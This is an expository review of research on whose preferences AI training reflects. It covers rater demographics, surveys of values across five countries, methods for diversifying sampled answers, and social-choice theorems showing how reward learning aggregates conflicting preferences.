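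An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose that white people are three-quarters of the population, and that they give model A an average rating of 70 and model B 66. Everyone else gives A 50 and B 60. The population's average is then 65 for A and 64.5 for B. A sample of white raters will usually choose A, because their average ratings differ by four points. In a mixed sample the expected gap is only half a point, which random error easily reverses, so that sample will choose B almost as often as A. The white raters more reliably choose the model with the higher overall average, but choosing A over B raises the population's average by half a point and lowers everyone else's by ten. Widening the pool can therefore be a mistake if the developer wants the highest average rating, but the mixed sample does better if the developer wants to avoid leaving a minority badly served.

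No sample could have found a model that suited most people every time. People rated the most popular model in the American sample highest only 45% of the time when they compared its replies with other models' replies. Chance alone would give 25% with four replies to choose from. Comparing it with all 20 of the other models at once could only have lowered its share.

Some of the other 55% may also have been happy with the winner, because someone who likes two replies almost equally will still rate one slightly higher. Kirk and colleagues recommend treating gaps of less than 5 to 10 points as ties. The 45% therefore reflects small fluctuations in people's ratings as well as real differences between people.

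The British sample gave similar results, but each sample had only about 300 people, too few to be representative on characteristics the researchers did not measure. The groups also talked about different things, so men could have preferred a model partly because it was good at the subjects they raised. The study covers only people's choices among 21 existing models, so it doesn't show what training on their feedback would produce.

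Ratings are also an imperfect measure of how well a model serves people. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed the instructions that PRISM's participants had written for an ideal AI system. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants. Yet when they fact-checked 50 of the conversations, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found two in which the participant had picked the reply with the most mistakes. A wider pool of raters would not necessarily correct that kind of error.

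### How well demographics predict a person's judgments

Most plans for wider recruitment sort people by age, sex, ethnicity or country. Critics object that these categories poorly predict how any one person will judge. Inferring an individual's view from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy. For example, even if white raters label African American English as toxic more often on average, a particular white rater may not.

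Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, measured how much knowing people's demographic groups helps predict their individual ratings. They took 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 people in the United States and trained a model to predict how each person would rate comments new to them. Another version also used the raters' gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, the researchers shuffled people between groups at random. The real groups did not significantly improve the predictions. For men, the model scored 68.0 out of 100 without groups, 67.7 with the real groups and 67.6 with the shuffled ones.

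This is a demanding test, because the model had already learned from each person's own ratings, which may reflect whatever their age would have added. For recruitment, the more important case is a person with no record, since most users never rate anything for the developer. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested that case with 2,614 raters and five kinds of judgment, including politeness and offensiveness. For raters the model had seen in training, adding their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat, and adding their individual identity improved them far more. For new raters, predictions that used demographic details were barely better than predictions from the text alone. The earlier gain from demographics had come mainly from raters with a unique combination of characteristics, which identified them almost as well as a name would.

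*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of the effect in three other collections of ratings. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people's judgments of the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

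Even an effect this small can matter to a developer. Suppose that half of the users are older and half are younger, and that 62.5% of the older users want the religious reply to the message about loss, but only 37.5% of the younger ones do. Age then explains just 6.25% of the variation between people, and guessing a user's preference from her age would be wrong 37.5% of the time. But a developer that hired only younger raters would conclude that a clear majority of users wants the secular reply, when users are evenly split.

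Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing each judgment into three parts: how people in general see the text, a shift associated with the person's demographic profile, and a personal remainder. The personal remainders act like random error, so averaging over many people shrinks them, but it doesn't shrink the demographic shift. So demographic information did little to improve predictions for individuals, but it helped predict how whole populations would split. Demographic quotas can therefore correct a developer's estimate of how many users want each reply, but they can't identify those users.

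### Choosing whom to ask

A developer could recruit people by viewpoint instead. Orlikowski and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues (2024), who found that attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics, although they used a single dataset with only 600 training examples. For the message about loss, the developer would ask recruits whether religion has comforted them in grief, rather than their age. Each subject would need its own screening question, though. The developer would also need to know how its users would answer that question to set quotas, and no census records this.

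Another option is to ask more people about each reply. Ali and colleagues had about three raters per reply. If users split evenly, the average of three yes-or-no answers will typically miss the true split by 29 percentage points. With 81 people, the average number per item in one of the datasets Wang and colleagues used, the typical error is under 6 points. But extra ratings leave less money for other prompts. One safety dataset in *Beyond Demographics* has 36,050 ratings of 350 conversations. At three ratings each, the same number of ratings would have covered about 12,000 conversations. Collecting more ratings per reply makes more sense for prompts about grief or politics than for prompts on which nearly everyone agrees.

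Recruiting more people from a neglected group is not enough if their judgments are not used in training. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares language models with people on content moderation. The models' judgments differed most from those of the largest group of raters, which had 169 members.

Having an AI system imitate the missing raters would be cheaper, but the imitation can fail for the groups that most need it. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares 11 models before and after training to follow instructions. In the trained versions, telling the model to judge as a white person or a man brought its judgments closer to that group's. Telling it to judge as a Black person, an Asian person or a woman moved its judgments further away, mainly on offensiveness. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model generate several viewpoints within each demographic group,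 which cut the error in estimating public opinion survey results by 8% to 26% compared with an earlier method. They used the surveys to check the simulated opinions, not to train the model.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, combine simulated and human judgments. An AI model first guesses each person's choices, and the developer then pays for real answers where they should do the most good. The value of asking a person about one comparison is roughly proportional to

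s × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

where s is the expected error in the AI's guess and w is the weight the developer gives that person. U measures, from 0 to 1, how accurately the training data already reflect her preferences, and ρ determines how strongly the method favours people with a low U. At ρ = 1, the last factor is always 1, so how well the data already serve someone makes no difference. At ρ = −5, correcting an error for someone with a U of 0.75 counts about 59% more than correcting an equal error for someone with a U of 0.85.

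In simulations, the researchers had a budget for real answers to 20% of the comparisons. The worst-served tenth of people had an average U of about 0.82 when those comparisons were chosen at random and about 0.87 when the researchers' method chose them. Training models on the resulting data closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average accuracy between training on AI guesses alone and training on real answers alone.

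Giving some people priority left others worse off. With ρ at 1, the researchers doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people. That tenth received more than a third of the budget, and its average U rose by 9 to 10 percentage points. But average U fell both for everyone taken together and for the worst-served tenth.

These training experiments used written profiles with artificial preferences instead of people, so they don't show how well the method works with real people. The method also relies on other AI models to estimate where the first model's guesses are wrong. If all of these models misjudge a group in the same way, as *The Ghost Annotator* suggests today's models may do, the estimated errors will be small and the method will rarely collect feedback from that group. The developer could guard against this by using part of its budget for comparisons chosen at random.

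## Surveys of how widely people's preferences differ

A developer can also survey a large national sample to learn how preferences differ. Most opinion polls cover subjects such as God or immigration, and people's views on those don't reveal what kind of wedding toast they want from an assistant. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a survey about AI answers themselves. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India) and matched each sample to the national population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. Matching can leave some selection bias, but these samples are far closer to the public than any developer's known pool of raters.

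### Two dimensions of values

To decide which differences to look for, the researchers first tested four dimensions on about 200 people per country, who could write their own reply if they liked none of those offered. Two of the dimensions divided people most. Both come from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who found that these two explain much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll.

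One dimension runs from *traditional* to *secular-rational* values. People with traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, while those with secular-rational values emphasise reason and individual choice. The other dimension runs from *survival* to *self-expression* values. People with survival values put economic and physical security first and tend to have little trust in outsiders, while those with self-expression values prioritise autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions. The religious reply to the message about loss would fall towards the traditional end of the first dimension. Asked about a career change, an assistant might emphasise a steady income, which reflects survival values, or fulfilling work, which reflects self-expression values.

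### The spread within each country

Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose one of four short answers to each. The researchers had picked three by hand, one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was the ordinary answer of Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, where most of the researchers work. About 70% of the prompts used the two main dimensions. A traditional or survival answer counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one as 1. A person's score on a dimension was the average of these values across their choices.

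Scores were distributed similarly in all five countries. They clustered around the balanced middle, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four possible combinations, such as traditional with self-expression. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries were similar because the prompts were everyday and non-political, whereas Inglehart and Welzel used questions about matters like abortion and national pride. For everyday, non-political prompts, recruiting in more countries would add little variety along the two dimensions.

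The spread within countries is harder to interpret because each score is based on few choices. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if they were evenly divided. The main analysis excluded every case where someone chose Llama's ordinary answer, which Americans did 61% of the time. That leaves a typical American with about three choices per dimension. If everyone picked at random among the three handwritten types, 37% of people would still score below the middle on each dimension and 37% above it, and about one in seven would land in each corner, so some of the measured spread must be due to chance. Participants also had to pick an answer even if they liked none of them, and may have picked it for its tone rather than its values.

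Participants chose Llama's ordinary answer 35% of the time in India and 45% to 61% of the time in the other countries, compared with the 25% expected from an even split among four answers. The researchers left these choices out because the ordinary answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so participants often had two answers of that type to choose from. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring people's values with a balanced set of answers, but a developer who wants to know whether users are content with ordinary answers should count them. With these choices included, the scores leaned towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational values, and many people in every country still favoured survival values.

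### How 21 models answered the same prompts

The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and let them answer freely. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one and judged which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. They leaned the same way, though less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values.

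The models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score that any model had on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who were at or above both. If those lowest scores had been 0.6 and 0.7, for example, a person with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 would not have counted as matched, because the second score is below 0.7. The figure describes people's average leanings, so it does not mean that people disliked 59% of the answers. It could rise or fall if each person made more choices.

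GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own labels for 80% to 84% of the handwritten answers on the traditional dimension and 88% to 91% on the other. It had to name one answer as more secular-rational unless its two readings tied exactly, so a reply that only left out religion could count as secular-rational. Counting it that way may be fair from a devout user's point of view, since such a reply also lacks what she wanted. But the models' scores then partly reflect omission rather than active promotion of secular values.

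### Varied raters and near-identical answers

These leanings limit what wider recruitment can achieve. Developers usually collect answers for comparison by running a model several times on the same prompt, with some randomness in its choice of words. When the researchers drew four answers this way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival answer. Adding randomness did not reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

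Suppose a developer shows 500 devout raters and 500 secular ones four replies to the message about loss, all of which recommend time and talking to friends. The devout raters cannot choose a reply that mentions faith, so they will choose by length or warmth, as the secular raters do. The developer may then conclude that the two groups want the same thing. Hiring another 5,000 devout raters to compare the same replies would only make that conclusion look more certain.

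Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to have one model write all four answers at once, using the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because having one kind of answer in a set makes a second of the same kind less likely. For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four separate runs of GPT-4o all produced "Of course!" and a question. When the model was asked for four different answers together, one defended taking a break, another offered to talk through the task, and a third suggested working for just five minutes.

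With this method, the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. The models evidently could write such answers but rarely did so by default. Even with the method, 40% of sets had no traditional answer. The model also determines what counts as diverse, so raters cannot show a preference for a kind of answer it never produces.

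Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, give reasons for caution about broader claims that models all write alike. They re-examined a study that had reported two clusters in 25 models' metaphors about time, and found one dominant image, a river, and many rarer ones. Much of the measured similarity arose because the texts answered the same prompt. Some similarity remained beyond what the shared prompt explained, but changing the prompt reliably increased variety, which supports the remedy. This criticism applies less to the survey by Zhang and colleagues because it compares models with people on stated dimensions instead of measuring how similar the texts are.

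### Training on more varied answers

The researchers tested whether the choice of answers affects what a model can learn. They took about 5,500 opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of answers: repeated runs of Llama 3.3, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and deliberately different answers from Llama 3.3. An AI judge played a rater who always favors one particular value, for example by choosing the most traditional answer available. The researchers trained two Llama models on the judge's choices using four methods, then had the same judge compare the trained models' answers with those of the untrained models on 608 other prompts. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference.

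The table shows the win rates for the larger model after direct preference optimisation.

| Value the judge favoured | Repeated runs of one model | Replies from 21 models | Deliberately different answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

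Asking one model for deliberately different answers was more useful than asking 21 models separately, though not in every case. Across the three methods that retrain the model, win rates with the deliberately different answers ranged from 55% to 96%. The fourth method only puts ten examples into the prompt. With that method, the smaller model did worse at survival values when the examples were these answers (43%) than when they were the 21 models' replies (49%).

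Using the same judge for training and testing is defensible here because the experiment tests whether a model can learn any given rater's preference. But no people took part, and the win rate measures which answer shows more of a value, not which answer is better. In some runs on the original PRISM replies, models ended up answering "no" to almost everything until the researchers strengthened the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

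### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used their method to collect real people's choices in a dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. PRISM has about 27,000 comparisons, almost all in English. The typical participant in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which makes it easier to study one person's tastes. Participants also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

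At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the data can show how opinion splits on a single request. But ten is a small sample. If users are evenly divided, an estimate of the split from ten people is typically off by 16 percentage points.

These participants were less typical of their countries than the survey's participants were. In each country, roughly three-quarters or more had completed post-secondary education, and 69% of the Indian participants were men. All needed some English to follow the instructions, and people over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers told the model that drafted their 1,146 ready-made prompts to avoid politics and emotional health, so messages about grief had to come from prompts the participants wrote. The instructions encouraged participants to raise topics such as religion and family.

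*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Community Alignment by training a small Llama model on it and comparing the model's answers to 900 dilemmas with published cultural profiles of India and Brazil. Training improved the match moderately for India but not for Brazil. The paper's own dataset, which AI models wrote from the survey answers of people in 20 countries, worked better on this measure. But the profiles are national averages based on middle managers, while Community Alignment is most informative about differences within a country. Models trained on the paper's dataset also kept only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles.

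### Comparing models with opinion polls

Before these datasets existed, researchers mostly compared models with polls designed for people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned questions from the Pew Research Center's American polls into a test called OpinionQA. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA from Pew and World Values Survey questions to compare models with people in other countries. According to a summary in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), the models' opinions resembled those of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people, and gaps persisted even when a prompt told the model to represent a particular country.

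Those models are obsolete, and later work has cast doubt on the precision of such tests. Nguyen and Ahmad asked 12 models, most of them small, ten questions from international values surveys in 30 wordings. Every model they could place fell on the self-expression side, as in earlier studies. But for 42% of model-question pairs, answers varied more with wording and chance than they typically differed between models. Changing only the tone of the instructions shifted one model's position by about as much as some countries differ from each other.

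A model's political answers can also depend on the language of the questions. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models a 62-statement political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. In four or five of the ten possible pairs of models, the model that ranked higher in English ranked lower in Spanish or French, though some of these pairs were nearly level to begin with. The paper also cites a study of five Western European languages that found very few significant differences, so the size of the effect depends on the questionnaire and the models.

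The same is true of the order of the possible answers. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order changed a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *AuAu* (2026), the average change across models was only about 0.03 on a scale twice as long.

Newer models' answers still depend on how a researcher frames the question. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4 and three other models, and measured the distance between the models' answers and people's on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers in English were about 0.34 away. Telling it the user's country brought its answers only 0.007 closer, and having it play a person from that country brought them 0.031 closer. Asking it to predict how such a person would answer worked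 best, bringing them 0.073 closer. A model's own answers are therefore a poor guide to how well it can predict other people's.

A model can also match people's average answer to each survey question without matching how their answers are related. For example, people who say that God is very important in their lives may be more likely to object to abortion. A model could reproduce the average answer to both questions but not that connection. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that high average agreement with the World Values Survey did not guarantee that a model's answers were related in the way people's are.

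Polls remain useful for controlled experiments. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained models on mixtures ranging from entirely one group's answers to entirely the other's. On the subjects covered in training, every training method exaggerated the imbalance. For example, when 60% of the training examples gave the Democrats' answer, the model gave it more than 60% of the time. Having the model reason before it answered reduced the effect. So a developer could recruit people in the right proportions and still get a model that overstates the majority's view.

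### Matching a population while reversing its halves

A model can match a whole population perfectly and still be wrong about everyone in it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show this with an invented example, which also works for the message about loss. Suppose half of the users are devout and half are not. Of the devout users, 80% want the religious reply, and of the others, 20% do. Across all users, the share is

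0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%.

Now suppose a model gives the religious reply to 20% of the devout users and 80% of the others. Its overall share is also 50%, so comparing totals shows no error, even though the model is off by 60 percentage points within each half.

If the model chooses at random within each half, a devout user has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of wanting the religious reply and receiving it, and a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) of wanting the secular reply and receiving it. So 32% of devout users get the reply they want, and the figure is the same for the other half. Tossing a coin for each user would satisfy 50%. Even a model with the correct shares in both halves would satisfy only 68%, whereas giving each half its majority's reply would satisfy 80%, so matching a distribution of opinions, even group by group, is a different aim from giving people what they want.

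### Preferences that change between surveys

The participants in Zhang and colleagues' survey answered only once, so their choices cannot show how preferences change over the years. Existing language models are not a reliable substitute for repeating the survey. In *ChronoCulture* (2026), Llama 3.3 predicted how answers about the importance of religion had changed between two survey years. It underestimated the change in the United States, missed it in Australia, overestimated it in South Korea and got its direction wrong in India.

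An assistant that relies on an outdated estimate of its users' values might also make them slower to change their minds. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulated people whose circumstances change, each with an assistant that keeps a running estimate of the person's values and draws the person towards it. When this pull was strong and did not adapt, people could remain attached to values that no longer suited their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues assumed the pull rather than measuring it, so their simulation shows how outdated preferences could become entrenched but not how likely that is.

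## Mathematical results on turning conflicting preferences into one score

Suppose a developer has eliminated sampling error by asking all its users to compare every pair of replies to the message about loss. It still has to give each reply a single score, and one set of scores cannot match the preferences of people who disagree. Any training method therefore contains a rule for settling disagreements, even if nobody at the company chose it. Social choice theorists, who study voting and other ways of combining preferences, have described many such rules and their faults.

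### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that ordinary reward learning ranks replies by their *Borda count*. In a Borda election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate the voter ranks lower. A reply's equivalent score is its average win rate against the alternatives.

Suppose reply A is religious, B is secular and C is a list of practical tasks. The ranking is A, B, C for 60% of users and B, C, A for the other 40%.

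| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (religious) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B (secular) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C (list of tasks) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B gets the highest score, although a majority ranks A first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with the same structure, in which five people rank colours.

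This happens because the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores make each reply's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the reply with the most actual wins must have the highest score. Here the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. They imply that B beats A 58% of the time, but B actually beats A 40% of the time.

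The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any reply any score. Real training only approximates these conditions.

B is a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last, but it wins only because the developer included C, which is no one's first choice. Without C, A would have won by 60 to 40. The outcome therefore depends on which replies the developer compares. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that users can also exploit the rule. If the 60% falsely said that they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

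### Strength of preference

A comparison records which reply a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer reply A and 40% strongly prefer reply B. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 60% value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value, or *utility*, is 0.36 for A and 0.7 for B. But A wins 60% of the comparisons, so it gets the higher score.

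If people always choose the reply they value more, the record would be the same if the 60% badly wanted A and the 40% mildly wanted B, but A would then have the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm working from such comparisons alone can always rank replies by average utility. They imagine a college adviser chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the few students who need them.

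Average utility isn't obviously the right goal either. It requires a common scale for different people's feelings, and it gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

### Distortion

People's inconsistency gives some information about the strength of their preferences, because someone who barely prefers A will sometimes choose B. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far this helps. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every reply and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with β times the gap between her own utilities in place of the gap between scores. β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. At β = 5, a user who values one reply at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time, but if the gap is 0.1, she picks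 it only 62% of the time.

The *distortion* of a training method is

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves

for the population in which this ratio is worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the value they could have had. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

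D = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

however many users take part. D is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10.

Their proof uses a population like this one, with β = 5. One reply is worth 1 to 20% of users and nothing to everyone else. Each of the other replies is worth 0.1 to the remaining 80% and nothing to the 20%. The special reply wins almost exactly half its comparisons, because the 20% almost always choose it and the 80%, who only slightly prefer the other replies, still choose it often. The other replies also win half of theirs, so the data don't distinguish the special reply from the rest, even though its average utility is 0.2 and that of each other reply is 0.08.

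| Method | Distortion with no limit on changing the starting model | Distortion with such a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest any method can guarantee | D, about β/2 for large β | D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Ordinary RLHF | At least about β for large β, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without bound for some ways of choosing pairs |

The limit in the last column corresponds to the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. RLHF can do badly under this limit because the reward model fits common comparisons better than rare ones. Suppose raters mostly compare other replies with one very popular reply, which the starting model almost never writes. The limit keeps the trained model from writing that reply often, so training has to favor one of two less popular replies. Raters seldom compared those two with each other, so the reward model may rank them in the wrong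 order.

*Nash learning* avoids a single score. It trains a model to write replies that people prefer, on average, to those of any competing model. It has lower distortion, but this does not protect minorities. In the example with three replies, it would always give the religious reply, A, because A beats both B and C head to head. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there is no penalty for changing the starting model, Nash learning mixes several replies only when no reply beats every other one head to head.

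All these figures are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues did not estimate β from real raters. They also left open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the compared replies appear as often as the starting model would produce them. That case excludes the mismatch that causes the exponential result.

### Arrow's theorem and majority cycles

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that rules for combining rankings face an unavoidable conflict. Take any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into one shared ranking, whatever those rankings are. It cannot meet all of these conditions:

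- If everyone prefers A to B, the shared ranking puts A above B.
- The shared order of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Borda count breaks the condition about A and B, because adding the list of tasks reversed their order. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to RLHF. A developer that wants one shared ranking has to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions, but some rules may still be better than others, and AI systems may still be able to serve people who disagree. The theorem covers rules that must work for every conceivable set of rankings, and real preferences may be more orderly. It also uses only rankings, so it would not apply if someone could measure and compare the strength of people's preferences. It does not apply to a system that gives different users different replies.

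The paper also discusses Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule can work for every set of preferences, always respect unanimous wishes, and give at least two people the final say over something personal, such as whether the condolence messages they receive mention God. These requirements can conflict because people may care about the messages that others receive.

Majority preferences may not form a ranking. Suppose a third of users rank the replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, and no set of scores can match all three majorities. Liu and colleagues proved that a reward model can match the majority on every pair only if there are no such cycles.

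If three people each pick one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) form a cycle. Liu and colleagues showed that the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of replies grows, even if some rankings are likelier than others. But they assume that each person's ranking is drawn at random. Real people share many tastes, so the theorem does not show how common cycles are in actual feedback.

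### Axioms that reward learning violates

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examines reward learning against two axioms. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply gets the higher score. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the reward model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model is able to produce it. Ordinary reward learning violates the second axiom in the example above, where the majorities give the ranking A, B, C but the scores give B, A, C.

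Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality, meaning that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response scores higher. But a real reward model computes its scores from features of the text. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest kind, in which the score is a weighted sum of features, and proved that standard training can produce a model that violates a unanimous preference.

Their construction can be adapted to condolence messages. In this example, each reply has one number for religious content and another for warmth, and the three training replies have the values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Sixty percent of users judge a reply by the sum of its two numbers. The other 40% want as little religion as possible and ignore warmth. The two groups rank the replies in opposite orders, and the best-fitting weights are about 0.27 for religion and zero for warmth.

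Another reply has the values (0.9, 1.2). Everyone prefers it to the reply at (1, 1), because its sum is 2.1 instead of 2 and it is less religious. But it scores 0.24, while the reply at (1, 1) scores 0.27. Ge and colleagues showed that such failures can occur even when the unanimous comparison is in the training data. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) report in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that this proof contains a wrong value, but that correcting it restores the result.

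A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a reply everyone prefers can still get the lower score when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network. Disagreement limits how far apart the scores can be, because a large gap is penalised heavily whenever someone chose the lower-scoring reply. Within that limit, common comparisons and those between very different replies have the most influence, and they can outweigh a unanimous preference between similar replies. Under idealised conditions, with comparisons spread evenly over every kind of difference between replies, a weighted sum satisfies Pareto optimality but can still violate majority consistency.

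These theorems show that bad datasets exist, but not that they are common. Unanimity is also rare among hundreds of raters, so Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles as the voters. In that setting, a reply could be more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another and still get the lower score, which would be a serious fault in a system trained on AI feedback.

Some methods satisfy both axioms. Ge and colleagues' method fills the ranking one place at a time. It favours replies that win the most head-to-head majorities, but allows only placements that respect unanimous preferences and that a weighted sum can produce. Nasipuri and colleagues start from a weighted sum and add the smallest corrections that make the scores obey the axioms. These corrections do not extend to new replies, so Nasipuri and colleagues also developed a version that penalises the weighted sum for each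 comparison it gets wrong. On one real dataset, the penalised sum violated the axioms 16% less often than an ordinary weighted sum.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result in defence of RLHF: it satisfies majority consistency if only one person judges each pair. But that person is then the majority for the pair, so the guarantee applies to the recorded votes, not to what most users want.

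### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer can choose its rule openly instead of accepting the one built into reward learning. *MaxMin-RLHF* chooses the model that maximises

the smallest of U₁, U₂, …, Uₖ

where each U is one group's average utility. Suppose the religious reply is worth 1 to the devout 60% of users and 0.3 to everyone else, while the secular reply is worth 0.6 and 0.8. The religious reply has the higher average, 0.72 against 0.68. But the worst-off group gets 0.3 from the religious reply and 0.6 from the secular one, so MaxMin-RLHF chooses the secular reply.

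This rule puts any gain for the worst-off group above any loss to the others, however large. It also requires the developer to define the groups and compare their satisfaction. Ding and colleagues, who choose whose feedback to buy, use a formula that allows intermediate positions. Leaving out a small constant, it maximises

w₁U₁^ρ/ρ + w₂U₂^ρ/ρ + …

with a logarithm in place of the power when ρ = 0. The weights w and the exponent ρ work as in their buying rule: ρ = 1 gives the weighted average, and at very low values only the worst-off matter. Applied to the two replies, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it switches from religious to secular at a ρ of about 0.56. No theorem says which ρ is right.

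*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) compares what each group gets with the best that a fixed mix of replies could do for that group. Its method can give different groups different replies, and it achieves the distortion D for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. The test used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The developer must still decide which groups receive the guarantee.

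### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is *distributional preference learning*, which predicts a range of scores for each reply. In one version, the reward model estimates an average score μ and a spread σ, and the link to people's choices becomes

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap into a probability. A large σ means that people value the reply differently or that something missing from the data affects their judgments. More data will not make it disappear.

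They tested this on Anthropic's early preference data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the reward model labels for which was which. The method still detected the conflict. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the combined data.

The researchers then ranked answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, by the first percentile of each answer's range of scores. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts, while the best distributional model did so for 13%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. However, the conflict in the data came from two sets of instructions, so the test does not show how well the method handles people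 with different values.

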